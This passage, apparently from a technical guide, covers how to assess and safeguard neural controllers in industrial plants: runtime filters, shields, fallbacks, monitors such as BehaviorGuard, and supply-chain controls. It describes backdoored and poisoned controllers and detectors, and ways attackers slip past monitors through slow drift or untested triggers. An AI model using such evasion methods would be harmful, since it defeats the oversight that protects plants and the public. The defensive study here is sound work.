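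The decision module must switch to the fallback before the plant reaches a limit, because by then it may be too late to keep the plant from crossing it. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback can take over and keep the plant safe from then on. Its decision module switches to the fallback if the proposed command could lead to an unsafe state during the next step or leave the plant in an unrecoverable state at the end of that step.

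The proportional controller from the reachability example would make a good fallback for the tank. It shuts the inflow at 2.5 m and above, so every level from 1.9 to 3.0 m is recoverable as long as the outflow stays between 0 and 0.02 m³/s. If the neural controller commands full inflow at 2.8 m, the level could reach 3.05 m, so the module switches to the fallback, which shuts the inflow. Unlike the tank filter, the module also has a lower limit. It switches if the neural controller commands zero inflow at 1.95 m, because the level could fall to 1.85 m.

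Damare and colleagues tested their design on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a neural controller regulated the voltage of a solar installation. They report that the microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural controller.

In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Newer versions can switch back to the learned controller. Damare and colleagues' module does so once the plant seems likely to stay clear of the switching condition for several steps. Switching back restores performance after a brief mistake, but each time it also gives a triggered controller another chance to do damage, and the plant could end up alternating between the two controllers. After an unexplained switch, a person should decide when the learned controller gets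 control back. Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller while the fallback runs the plant. Retraining may correct ordinary mistakes, but it can leave a backdoor in place.

Some plants have no fallback that anyone can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design for these plants. The decision module stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked and that would keep the plant safe indefinitely. At each step, the two controllers together propose a new sequence that begins with the learned controller's command. The module adopts the new sequence only if it can finish verifying it in time, and otherwise continues with the stored one. For the tank, the stored sequence could be to shut the inflow and leave it shut.

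Mehmood and colleagues prove that the plant stays safe whatever either controller outputs, provided that the module starts with a safe sequence and never accepts an unsafe one. A module that rejected everything would also meet this condition, so safety alone doesn't make the arrangement useful. They also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two components are as good as they can be. The arrangement takes extra computing time because the module has to check a whole sequence against an accurate plant model at every step.

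### Shields and barrier functions

A shield also corrects unsafe commands, but a program works out the corrections in advance from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the plant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. Its inlet valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, so six litres may enter before an open valve can close again. The shield therefore keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

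The program computed this shield in less than a second. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield always leaves at least one permitted command, and that it blocks a command only if a violation could follow under the model. In their experiments, which also included a simulated car and a video game, shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones. The shield's guarantees hold only while the plant behaves as the model allows. If the hot-water tank's inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow despite the shield.

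Unlike a safety rule that only shapes the rewards in training, a shield blocks unsafe commands in service. However, training with a shield can make its corrections harder to interpret. In one version that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the learner proposes an unsafe command, the shield substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives the reward for the safe one. The learner may keep proposing unsafe commands because it is not penalized for them. The shield then has to stay in place permanently, and a high number of corrections is no longer a sign that something is wrong. An assessor who wants to use corrections as a warning sign should ask how the supplier trained the controller.

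The tank filter lets the water use up all the remaining room in a single step. A control barrier function makes the approach more gradual. Let h = 3.0 − x be the room left below the limit. The filter then requires

next h ≥ (1 − α) × present h

where α is between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the original filter. With α = 0.2, the level can use at most a fifth of the remaining room per step, so the inflow can't exceed 0.04(3.0 − x). If the outlet closes at 2.0 m and the controller demands full inflow, the level reaches 2.59 m after 40 seconds instead of 3.0 m. In return, the controller can't hold the level above 2.5 m at the normal outflow.

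In a plant with many valves, a small optimisation usually runs at every step to find the permitted commands closest to those the controller outputs. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the theory to equipment with limited power, which matters because the guarantee fails if the valve or pump can't carry out the safe command.

### Rate limits and the safety instrumented system

A rate limit restricts how much a command may change from one step to the next. Suppose the tank's inflow can rise by at most 0.005 m³/s per step. If the outlet closes and a triggered controller commands full inflow, the water rises from 2.0 m to the level limit in about 55 seconds instead of 40. The rate limit reduces mechanical stress and delays the overflow but doesn't prevent it.

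A rate limit on the inflow can even cause an overflow if it also applies to decreases. Cutting the inflow from 0.05 m³/s to zero would then take ten steps, and with the outlet closed the water level would rise another 1.1 m in that time. The rate limit should therefore apply only to increases, or come before the filter so that the filter's command goes straight to the valve.

The safety instrumented system acts if all of this fails. For the tank, it might be a float switch at 3.0 m that closes a second inlet valve. If that valve takes ten seconds to close, the water can rise another 0.25 m, so the tank walls have to be higher than 3.25 m. The shutdown also interrupts the supply, so a triggered controller that causes a shutdown every day does real damage even if the tank never overflows. With a sound filter in place, such shutdowns should be very rare, so if one happens, the filter, the gauge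 or the valve has probably failed, and someone should find out which before the plant restarts.

### When the filter gets a false reading

The first main gap in these protections arises when the controller and the filter share a sensor or network. Suppose the gauge reads 0.3 m low, the outlet is closed, and the controller commands full inflow throughout.

| Time | True level | Level the filter reads | Inflow the filter lets through |
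|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.90 m | 2.60 m | 0.05 m³/s (full inflow) |
| 10 s | 3.15 m | 2.85 m | 0.03 m³/s |
| 20 s | 3.30 m | 3.00 m | 0 |

The filter's arithmetic is correct at every step, but the level is 0.15 m over the limit after ten seconds and 0.30 m over after twenty. The final overshoot equals the error in the gauge. Engineers can allow for ordinary error by lowering the filter's limit by the largest error they expect, so a gauge accurate to 0.05 m needs a limit of 2.95 m. This doesn't help against an attacker, who can make the error as large as they like. Such an attacker may not need a backdoor, since a controller without one will also overfill the tank if it receives a falsely low reading.

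Using three independent gauges makes the level reading harder to falsify. If the filter uses the highest reading instead of the middle one, an attacker has to falsify all three, but a single gauge stuck at 3.0 m then stops the inflow. That may be acceptable in a plant that can tolerate interruptions, but may not be in a waterworks that has to keep supplying a town.

Extra gauges don't help if all the readings pass through one PLC, as at Natanz. A filter on the same PLC as the controller has the same weakness, since whoever takes over the PLC can remove the filter. The filter should run on separate hardware, take its readings directly from the sensors, and be the last component before the valve.

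Two filters with the same software may also fail together. *GURU* (2026) reports that operating experience in nuclear plants suggests digital controls fail simultaneously mainly because identical copies of software share the same faults. The established defence is to use components of different design. For the tank, one such component could be a mechanical float switch, which has almost nothing in common with a neural controller.

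### Triton: an attack on the safety system

In 2017, attackers broke into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware that researchers named Triton. This let them reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. FireEye, a security company that studied the attack, reported that some of those controllers then went into a fail-safe state and stopped the process, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while preparing to do physical damage.

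The plant was fortunate that the attackers' mistake caused a shutdown. If they had disabled the protection without stopping the process, the plant would have kept running normally and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. The missing protection would have mattered only when the process became unsafe, and an attacker who also controlled a backdoored controller could have made it unsafe.

An assessor therefore can't assume the safety system will remain intact as a last defence. The safety system needs its own network, and engineers should regularly compare its program with a trusted copy. Many safety controllers have a physical switch that blocks changes to the program, and it should stay locked in that position except during supervised maintenance. People who can update the learned controller shouldn't also be able to update the safety system, because one stolen account could then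 defeat both.

### Harm inside the permitted limits

The second main gap is that a controller can cause harm without breaking any rule. Suppose the tank's trigger makes the controller alternate between an inflow of 0 and 0.04 m³/s. The average matches the normal outflow, so the level only moves between 2.0 and 2.1 m. Neither the filter nor the safety instrumented system ever acts, but the valve makes 8,640 large movements a day and will wear out early.

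Engineers can limit how often the valve moves, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with their three-second rule. If the tank's valve must keep each new setting for three steps, it can make at most 2,880 movements a day. But the filter must then leave room for three steps of inflow, so it can allow a change to 0.02 m³/s only when the level is at or below 2.7 m.

Plants also need limits on wasted energy and poor product. These limits usually cover a day or a week, because a single wasteful command looks harmless. A plant could set a maximum for energy used per tonne of product and test the product with instruments that the controller can't influence. The energy limit has to be based on what the learned controller normally achieves rather than on what the plant used before the controller was installed.

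An attacker who knows these limits can stay just inside them, but the limits still cap the damage. If a day's energy use can't exceed the usual amount by more than 5 per cent, a backdoor can waste at most that extra 5 per cent, and the owner can decide in advance whether the plant could tolerate that loss.

### Checking readings against physics

Monitoring can catch some of what the limits let through. A physical consistency check compares each new level with the one that the tank equation predicts:

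discrepancy = new reading − (old reading + 5(u − d))

If the level reading suddenly drops by 0.3 m, the discrepancy is −0.3 m and the check raises an alarm at once. An attacker could instead lower the reading by 1 mm per step, which might be within the gauge's ordinary noise, and reach the same 0.3 m drop after 50 minutes.

Adding up the discrepancies over time exposes the drift, but a flow meter that reads 1 per cent wrong at the normal outflow produces the same 1 mm discrepancy per step. Engineers can't use the check to distinguish an attack from a slightly inaccurate meter, so they would have to set its threshold high enough that neither triggers it. A second level gauge on separate wiring shows much faster which of the two is the cause.

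Consistency checks also miss a backdoor that responds to true readings. When the controller commands full inflow with the outlet closed, the water does rise, so every reading agrees with the equation. To catch this, a monitor has to check the commands themselves. It can compare them with those of an independent model, such as the proportional controller, and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than 0.01 m³/s for two steps in a row. At 2.25 m the proportional controller would set an inflow of 0.01 m³/s, so a command of 0.05 m³/s would differ by 0.04 m³/s, well above the threshold.

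Comparing the learned controller with a simple one works well if the two normally stay close. At Yokkaichi, where the policy's valve moves surprised the operators, this comparison would have raised many false alarms. Comparing the policy with a model trained separately on the plant's records would raise fewer, provided the records are clean.

### BehaviorGuard

Yu and colleagues designed BehaviorGuard to look for changes in the controller's behaviour, without reconstructing the trigger or using the rewards. It suits policies that assign a probability to each possible action. First, it records the mean and standard deviation of each probability in clean operation. In service, it calculates a drift score at every step:

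drift = ½ × the sum over all actions of ((probability − mean) / standard deviation)²

For example, a policy might raise, hold or lower the inflow with mean probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If every probability is one standard deviation from its mean, the score is 1.5. If a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 163.

BehaviorGuard flags a step if its score is above the 95th percentile of the clean scores. After five flagged steps in a row, it starts to replace the policy's actions, each with probability one half. The replacement is the most common action at the same point in clean runs. The table gives average scores for four video games whose policies TrojDRL had poisoned.

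| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, BehaviorGuard | Triggered, no defence | Triggered, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 465 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 775 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 1,673 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

Detection was also good, with an AUC above 0.90 in every game. The method recovered all of the performance lost to attacks that kept their false rewards within the normal range, whereas BIRD and SHINE did not. It needed about 19 minutes to record clean behaviour and increased the time to play 1,000 games from 13.75 to 16.2 minutes.

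The tank example shows why these results may not carry over to a plant. With the outlet closed and full inflow, the water reaches the limit after four steps, but BehaviorGuard doesn't act until the fifth. Its replacement actions also depend on the time of day rather than the current state. If the clean records show an inflow of 0.02 m³/s at that time, it will send 0.02 m³/s about half the time, even with the outlet closed and the water still rising. In an emergency that the clean records don't include, it could override a healthy controller that was correctly shutting off the inflow.

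Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs recalibration when conditions change. They leave two problems to future work: handling attackers who deliberately keep the drift small, and extending the drift constraint to continuous commands such as valve positions. In a plant, it would be safer to use the drift score as an alarm and leave overriding the controller to the filter or the fallback.

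### Monitors can have backdoors too

Many industrial monitors are themselves neural networks that a supplier trains on plant data. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in one. The detector, an autoencoder, compresses each set of readings and then reconstructs it. It learns only from normal operation, so it reconstructs normal readings well, and a large error suggests an attack.

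One study trained an attack detector on data based on a real water network with seven tanks, 11 pumps and five valves. Some of the training records contained the trigger, a combination of pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation, so the detector learned to treat it as normal. To hide an attack later, the attacker has to falsify the pump and valve states that the detector receives, but doesn't need to know in advance how the attack will affect the other readings.

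Recall is the share of attack records that the detector flags. On 1,000 selected attack records, an untampered detector had a recall of 0.999, while a detector with the most effective backdoor averaged 0.522. On the 14 separate attacks in the full data set, average recall fell from 0.58 to 0.19 in the attacker's best result. The backdoored detector completely missed two attacks in which the untampered detector had flagged about a third of the records.

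When the trigger was absent, overall accuracy fell only from 0.936 to 0.919. A customer who looked at accuracy alone would probably notice nothing, because most records are normal and the detector still classified those correctly. Recall without the trigger fell more, from 0.60 to 0.47, so recall is the better figure to check, though a customer needs a clean detector for comparison.

An attacker with access to a single PLC was much less effective, reducing the average recall on the 14 attacks only from 0.58 to 0.52. Separate PLCs with separate routes to the detector therefore provide some protection.

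A simple check might have exposed the trigger. The 12 pumps and valves in the trigger have 4,096 possible on/off combinations, and only 88 occur in the normal records. An alarm for any other combination would go off whenever someone used the trigger. But the list of normal combinations has to come from engineering rules or protected records, because a list compiled from the poisoned records would include the trigger. The alarm would also go off when operators had a good reason to use a new combination.

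### How many alarms a plant can handle

A check that runs every ten seconds runs 8,640 times a day. If it wrongly raises an alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, it produces

8,640 × 0.001 ≈ 8.6 false alarms a day

A plant with 50 such checks would have 432 false alarms a day, or one every 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If a real triggered action occurs once a year, a single check produces more than 3,000 false alarms for each real one. Operators will soon learn to dismiss them. If each alarm from a single check automatically switches the tank to its fallback controller for half an hour, the learned controller is out of use for more than four hours a day.

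Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce the false alarms to about three a year if successive errors were independent. On the same assumption, BehaviorGuard would make about one false intervention a year, because it flags 5 per cent of normal steps but intervenes only after five flagged steps in a row. The true numbers will be higher, since a noisy gauge or an unusual start-up in a real plant can cause errors at many steps in a row. Engineers should measure the false-alarm rate on the plant's own records, including start-ups and maintenance. Each extra step spent waiting can also add 0.25 m of water.

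### What to do after an alarm

At full inflow with the outlet closed, the tank's operator has 40 seconds. That is too short to read an alarm, work out what it means and decide what to do, so the filter or the fallback has to act first. The operator then has five jobs:

1. Keep the learned controller disconnected from the valves, even if the readings have returned to normal. A trigger may be present for only a few steps.
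2. Check the level with an instrument that the controller doesn't use, such as a sight glass.
3. If the two levels disagree, stop the inflow by a separate route. The fallback may be using the same false reading as the learned controller.
4. Save the controller and its records before anyone restarts, retrains or updates it, since any of these could destroy the evidence.
5. Call in both a process engineer and a security specialist. An unexplained command from a learned controller should always be enough to start a security investigation.

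The operator also needs permission to do this without being blamed for a false alarm, and practice running the plant without the learned controller.

An investigator will want to know exactly what happened at every step. The plant should record:

- every input as the controller received it, including clocks and status flags
- the command it proposed, the command the filter sent and the position the valve reached
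- readings from the independent sensors
- the controller's version and any values stored in its memory
- alarms, operator actions, maintenance work and changes to equipment

Fifty values every ten seconds, at eight bytes each, take up about 1.3 gigabytes a year, so a plant can keep all of them for the controller's service life. The plant should store these records on a system where neither the controller nor its supplier can change them.

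With these records, the investigator can feed the same inputs to a saved copy of the controller. If the copy gives the same harmful command, the cause is in the controller, and tests with slightly different inputs can show which conditions produce the command. If the copy behaves normally, someone may have altered the installed controller or changed its command on the way to the valve. Neither result proves intent, but the first calls for a new controller and the second for a search of the PLCs and the network.

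## Deciding whether to accept a controller

No test, proof or search can yet establish that a large neural controller has no backdoor. An assessor can still reach a sound decision by limiting what an undetected backdoor could do, and by demanding stronger evidence for controllers with more authority. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the controller's authority and work out the worst credible harm.
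2. List everyone who could alter it.
3. Control its origin.
4. Collect technical evidence.
5. Set conditions of use.
6. Reassess after every update.

### Authority, harm and access

The assessor assumes that the controller will give the worst commands its connections allow, at the worst moment, and works out what the plant would do. This analysis does not require an estimate of how likely a backdoor is, which nobody can supply. The assessor then repeats it with each protection out of action in turn.

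The exercise exposes a gap in the tank's runtime filter, which keeps the level from passing 3.0 m but allows a command of zero inflow. With zero inflow and the normal outflow, the level falls by 0.1 m per step, and the tank is empty after 200 seconds. If the tank supplies a town, an empty tank may be worse than an overflow.

A second rule closes the gap by having the filter raise the inflow to at least 0.02 m³/s whenever the level is below 1.6 m. One step at zero inflow can't take the level from 1.6 m to below 1.5 m, and after that the inflow at least matches the normal outflow. But under this rule, if the gauge sticks at 1.5 m while the outlet is closed, the filter will keep filling the tank, so the plant still needs the separate float switch.

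*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, advises owners to consider whether an established technology already meets their needs. If a PI loop holds the tank steady enough, there is no reason to take on the risk of a neural controller, and the assessment can stop there.

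The assessor lists everyone who can change the plant records, the simulator, the reward code, the training machine, the parameter file, the computer on site or the update channel. The list should go by account rather than job title, because an outsider who steals an account gets the same access. CISA tells operators, through its CI Fortify programme, to assume that attackers will already have some access to the plant's control network in a conflict (POWER, *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*). The assessor also lists who can alter the filter, the independent gauges and the logs. If one account can change both the controller and a protection against it, the owner should remove one of those rights before the assessment continues.

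### Controlling the origin

Each control in the table closes a different point of entry, and each leaves something for a malicious insider to try.

| Control | Point of entry it closes | What an insider could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data and parameters | Changes to a file in storage or on its way to the site | Falsify the data before signing, or sign an altered file |
| Records of simulator versions | An unrecorded change of simulator | Put the malicious change in an official version |
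| Reproducible training | Tampering with the training run or the finished parameters | Poison the data, code or simulator that both runs use |
| Independently repeated training | The supplier's code, rewards and simulator | Poison the plant records that both teams use |
| Separation of duties | A change that one person both makes and approves | Recruit or deceive the approver |
| Removal of inputs that identify the site | Triggers based on the site's name, equipment codes or the date | Use an operating state that the controller has to see |
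| Staged updates with rollback | A harmful update that reaches every unit at once | Choose a trigger that won't occur until the rollout is over |

A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was free of sabotage when it was signed. The plant should sign its records as they leave its own data store, and the supplier should sign the finished parameters. The computer that runs the controller should refuse to load anything without a valid signature.

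For each training run, the supplier should record the signed data files, the simulator version and settings, the reward code, the training code and the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices). If somebody later finds a fault in one simulator version, these records show which controllers were trained with it.

In reproducible training, a second team runs the supplier's training code on the supplier's data, using its own computers, and should get exactly the same parameters. A mismatch may mean tampering, or only that the program doesn't repeat its calculations exactly. NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that such randomness makes training code harder to verify.

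A match is reassuring only if the supplier didn't pick the seed. The taxonomy describes an attack that manipulates the random choices in training, and the full-access backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues is also hidden in chosen random numbers. The assessor should therefore choose the seed after the supplier has handed over the code and data.

A stronger check is for a second team to repeat the training independently, writing its own code and building its own simulator from the signed plant records. The new network will have different parameters, so the assessor compares the two controllers' commands. Suppose the commands from two tank controllers normally differ by less than 0.004 m³/s, but when the outlet closes, one controller commands 0.05 m³/s and the other commands zero. Someone has to explain that difference before either controller goes into service. The work may cost nearly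 as much as developing the controller twice, but the second network can also serve as the independent model that a monitor needs.

Few customers can give each job to a different company. Where one supplier builds the simulator and also trains and evaluates the controller, as at Fadhili, the customer can at least run the final tests itself and hold the key needed to authorise installation.

The tank's controller needs the level and the flows. It doesn't need the site's name, serial numbers or the date, and a network that never receives them can't respond to them. However, the process itself can identify the plant. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by 0.03 m³/s and the level rises by 0.15 m in ten seconds, the floor area must be

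10 × 0.03 / 0.15 = 2 m²

A network therefore has enough information to distinguish this tank from a larger one if it receives the flows and two successive levels, but not if it has no memory and receives only the present level and outflow.

In a staged update, the new version first runs beside the old one without controlling anything, then takes over one unit, and later the rest. The plant keeps the old version and its settings so that operators can revert quickly. Reverting helps only if the old version is free of sabotage, so the plant still needs a verified conventional fallback. Reinstalling an old version should also require approval, or an insider could bring back one with a known fault.

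### Evidence and conditions of use

The supplier should deliver the signed parameters before the assessor chooses the tests, and the assessor should keep some of the tests secret. Otherwise, anyone who knows the test plan can choose a trigger it doesn't cover. A PID loop needs a frequency sweep, while a neural controller needs tests at the extremes and in every known operating and maintenance state, a guided search, and a proof if the network is small enough. A search for hidden triggers can add to this evidence but can't replace it, because most defences against backdoors, according to NIST, were designed for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns.

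The conditions of use state the operating envelope, the protections that must be working, the records the plant must keep and what happens when the controller is switched off. "Revert to manual" is often a weak condition. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. If investigating a suspect controller takes two weeks, most of those organisations would need an automatic fallback.

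The fallback must also work without the supplier. CI Fortify tells operators to plan for weeks to months cut off from outside networks, so a plant can't depend on a controller that runs in the supplier's cloud. CISA and its partners suggest contract terms including the owner's right to disable AI features and the supplier's duty to report signs that the AI can take inappropriate action.

### Reassessment after an update

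An update is any change to the parameters, the code that prepares the inputs, the filter or the plant. New parameters invalidate the tests and proofs on the old network but not the filter's proof, because that proof holds for any command. A change to the plant can invalidate all of them. If a new internal wall cut the tank's floor area to 1.5 m², full inflow would raise the level by 0.33 m per step, and a filter that still assumed 2 m² could let the level reach 3.08 m.

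The joint guidance advises owners to update their models continuously with new plant data. That may keep a controller accurate, but it also gives attackers repeated chances to poison the data. The real poisoning cases in NIST's taxonomy involved a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning after release. **A plant should therefore freeze the controller's parameters between approved releases**, even if the controller becomes slightly less accurate.

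### What standards, guidance and law cover

**The joint guidance on AI in operational technology** is voluntary. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, keep a way back to conventional automation, and test away from the live plant before testing on it. It lists deliberate tampering through data poisoning and manipulated models among the risks, but doesn't discuss behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears. In October 2026 an industry coalition was still asking CISA for binding security rules even for industrial equipment owned by US federal agencies, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026).

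IEC 62443, the main international series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, is also designed to counter deliberate attackers. It calls for dividing a plant into zones and restricting traffic between them, and its supplier requirements cover secure development, signing keys and update authentication. These measures make it harder to reach a training machine or replace a file, but they don't provide a way to find hidden behaviour introduced through the supplier's own training process.

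IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, deal mainly with random hardware faults and systematic faults such as design errors. Both call for some analysis of security threats, but neither gives a method for finding a hidden response in a neural network. Like a systematic fault, a backdoor is present in every copy of the controller, but reviews meant to catch honest mistakes may miss it because somebody has concealed it.

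These standards are more useful for the protections around the controller. Under IEC 61511, a plant that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from a protective layer has to build that layer to the standard. If the safety argument depends mostly on a filter, the filter will usually fall under this rule.

**ISO/IEC TR 5469**, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report, so its guidance isn't binding. Among other arrangements, it covers the use of a conventional safety function to protect equipment controlled by AI, a description that fits the tank's filter well. Its successor, TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2026, and the comment period on a draft of its third part closed in April. The published scope of the new series includes "general considerations" on how security threats affect safety. That suggests the series will focus on faults,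 treat attacks as a secondary subject, and offer no method for finding triggers.

NIST's taxonomy is the only one of these documents that treats backdoors in detail. It describes the main defences and their limits, and recommends recording where data came from and protecting it against changes. It also calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that concentrates on attacks on AI agents, so it may add little about valve controllers. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a NIST profile for AI in critical infrastructure that will stress resistance to attack throughout a system's life, but it contains no requirements yet.

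**The EU AI Act** will impose legal duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk. The definition may cover a controller whose failure could injure people but not an optimiser that only saves energy. Chemical production isn't on the list, so a controller like Yokkaichi's would count as high-risk only by another route, such as the rules for machinery.

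The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records, allow human oversight and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data and manipulated pre-trained components. It doesn't specify what evidence would show that a network has no hidden trigger.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for safety components of products. One reason for the delay was to have technical standards and guidance ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

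### An acceptance case for the tank

Suppose a supplier wants a neural controller to set the tank's inflow directly, and both filter rules run on separate hardware. The trial results in the table are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level never passes 3.0 m | Proof of the filter's upper rule; engineers sent full-inflow commands to the installed filter with the outlet closed | The gauge may read low, or the valve may close late | Three gauges wired directly to the filter; upper limit set at 2.95 m for gauge error; float switch; valve timing test every six months |
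| The level never falls below 1.5 m | Proof of the filter's lower rule; engineers sent zero-inflow commands to the installed filter | A burst main may draw more than 0.02 m³/s, or the supply may fail | Lower rule starts at 1.65 m for gauge error; low-level alarm; operators can isolate the main |
| A backdoor can't quickly wear out the valve | In a six-month advisory trial, normal control needed about 200 valve movements a day | Extra wear below the cap | The fallback takes over after 400 movements in a day |
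| The installed network is the one the assessor tested | The site computer checks the signature at every start | The signer may have approved an altered file | Two people from different organisations sign each release |
| The controller responds safely in known states | Tests with the outlet open and closed, at start-up and at the extremes of every reading; comparison with an independently trained controller | The trigger may be a state that nobody tested | The filter stays active; any unexplained command starts an investigation |
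| The tank can run without the controller | The fallback ran the tank for two weeks | Staff may lose practice | Repeat the trial twice a year |

Most of the safety argument depends on the claims about the level, which hold whether or not the controller has a backdoor. The claim about safe responses in known states has the weakest evidence. Without the filter, the rest of the argument would give an assessor no good reason to accept the controller.

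### Advice and direct control

Modest evidence is enough if the same network only recommends target levels to an operator, within the earlier range of 1.8 to 2.2 m, and an ordinary PLC loop carries out the ones the operator accepts. The assessor needs to see that the PLC rejects any target outside the range and allows at most one change an hour, that the loop passes a step test and a frequency sweep, and that the network gives sensible advice on a year of old records. Training a second network would probably cost more than the possible harm justifies. The case for acceptance should rest on the limits in the PLC, because operators can start accepting whatever the screen recommends out of habit.

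A neural network that controls the plant directly, without a filter, can overfill the tank in 40 seconds. To accept this arrangement, the assessor would need evidence, renewed after every update, that the network has no harmful response in any state the plant can reach. A proof may provide that evidence for a very small network, but the assessor should refuse direct control by most others. The assessor can accept a network behind an independent filter, because the evidence about overflow then concerns two short rules instead of the network.

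The joint guidance recommends keeping a person in the loop but also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Nobody can reliably review a command every ten seconds, so for this tank the filter has to check the commands. This makes the filter and its gauges the obvious targets for an attacker, and the owner should spend accordingly on protecting them.

### When the case becomes paperwork

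A supplier can fill in an acceptance table without learning anything about the controller, and people who already believe a system is safe tend to collect documents that support that belief. Something like this happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that a type with decades of service must be safe. An independent adviser had supported the case without reading the contractor's reports.

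A second person's approval is useful only if that person works for the owner or a regulator, can read the simulator and training code, chooses their own tests and can reject the controller. The EU AI Act doesn't guarantee such a review, because it lets suppliers of high-risk systems for water and energy supply assess their own products.

Owners can also test the reviewers. Suppose a separate team plants harmless backdoors in ten copies of the tank controller, mixes them with clean copies and destroys them all afterwards. If the reviewers find all ten backdoors without flagging any clean copies, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than about 26 per cent of backdoors of that kind. If they find only four, the owner learns that the plant's safety depends almost entirely on the filter. The test doesn't cover kinds of backdoor that the team didn't think to plant, so the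 conditions of use should stay in force even after a perfect result.
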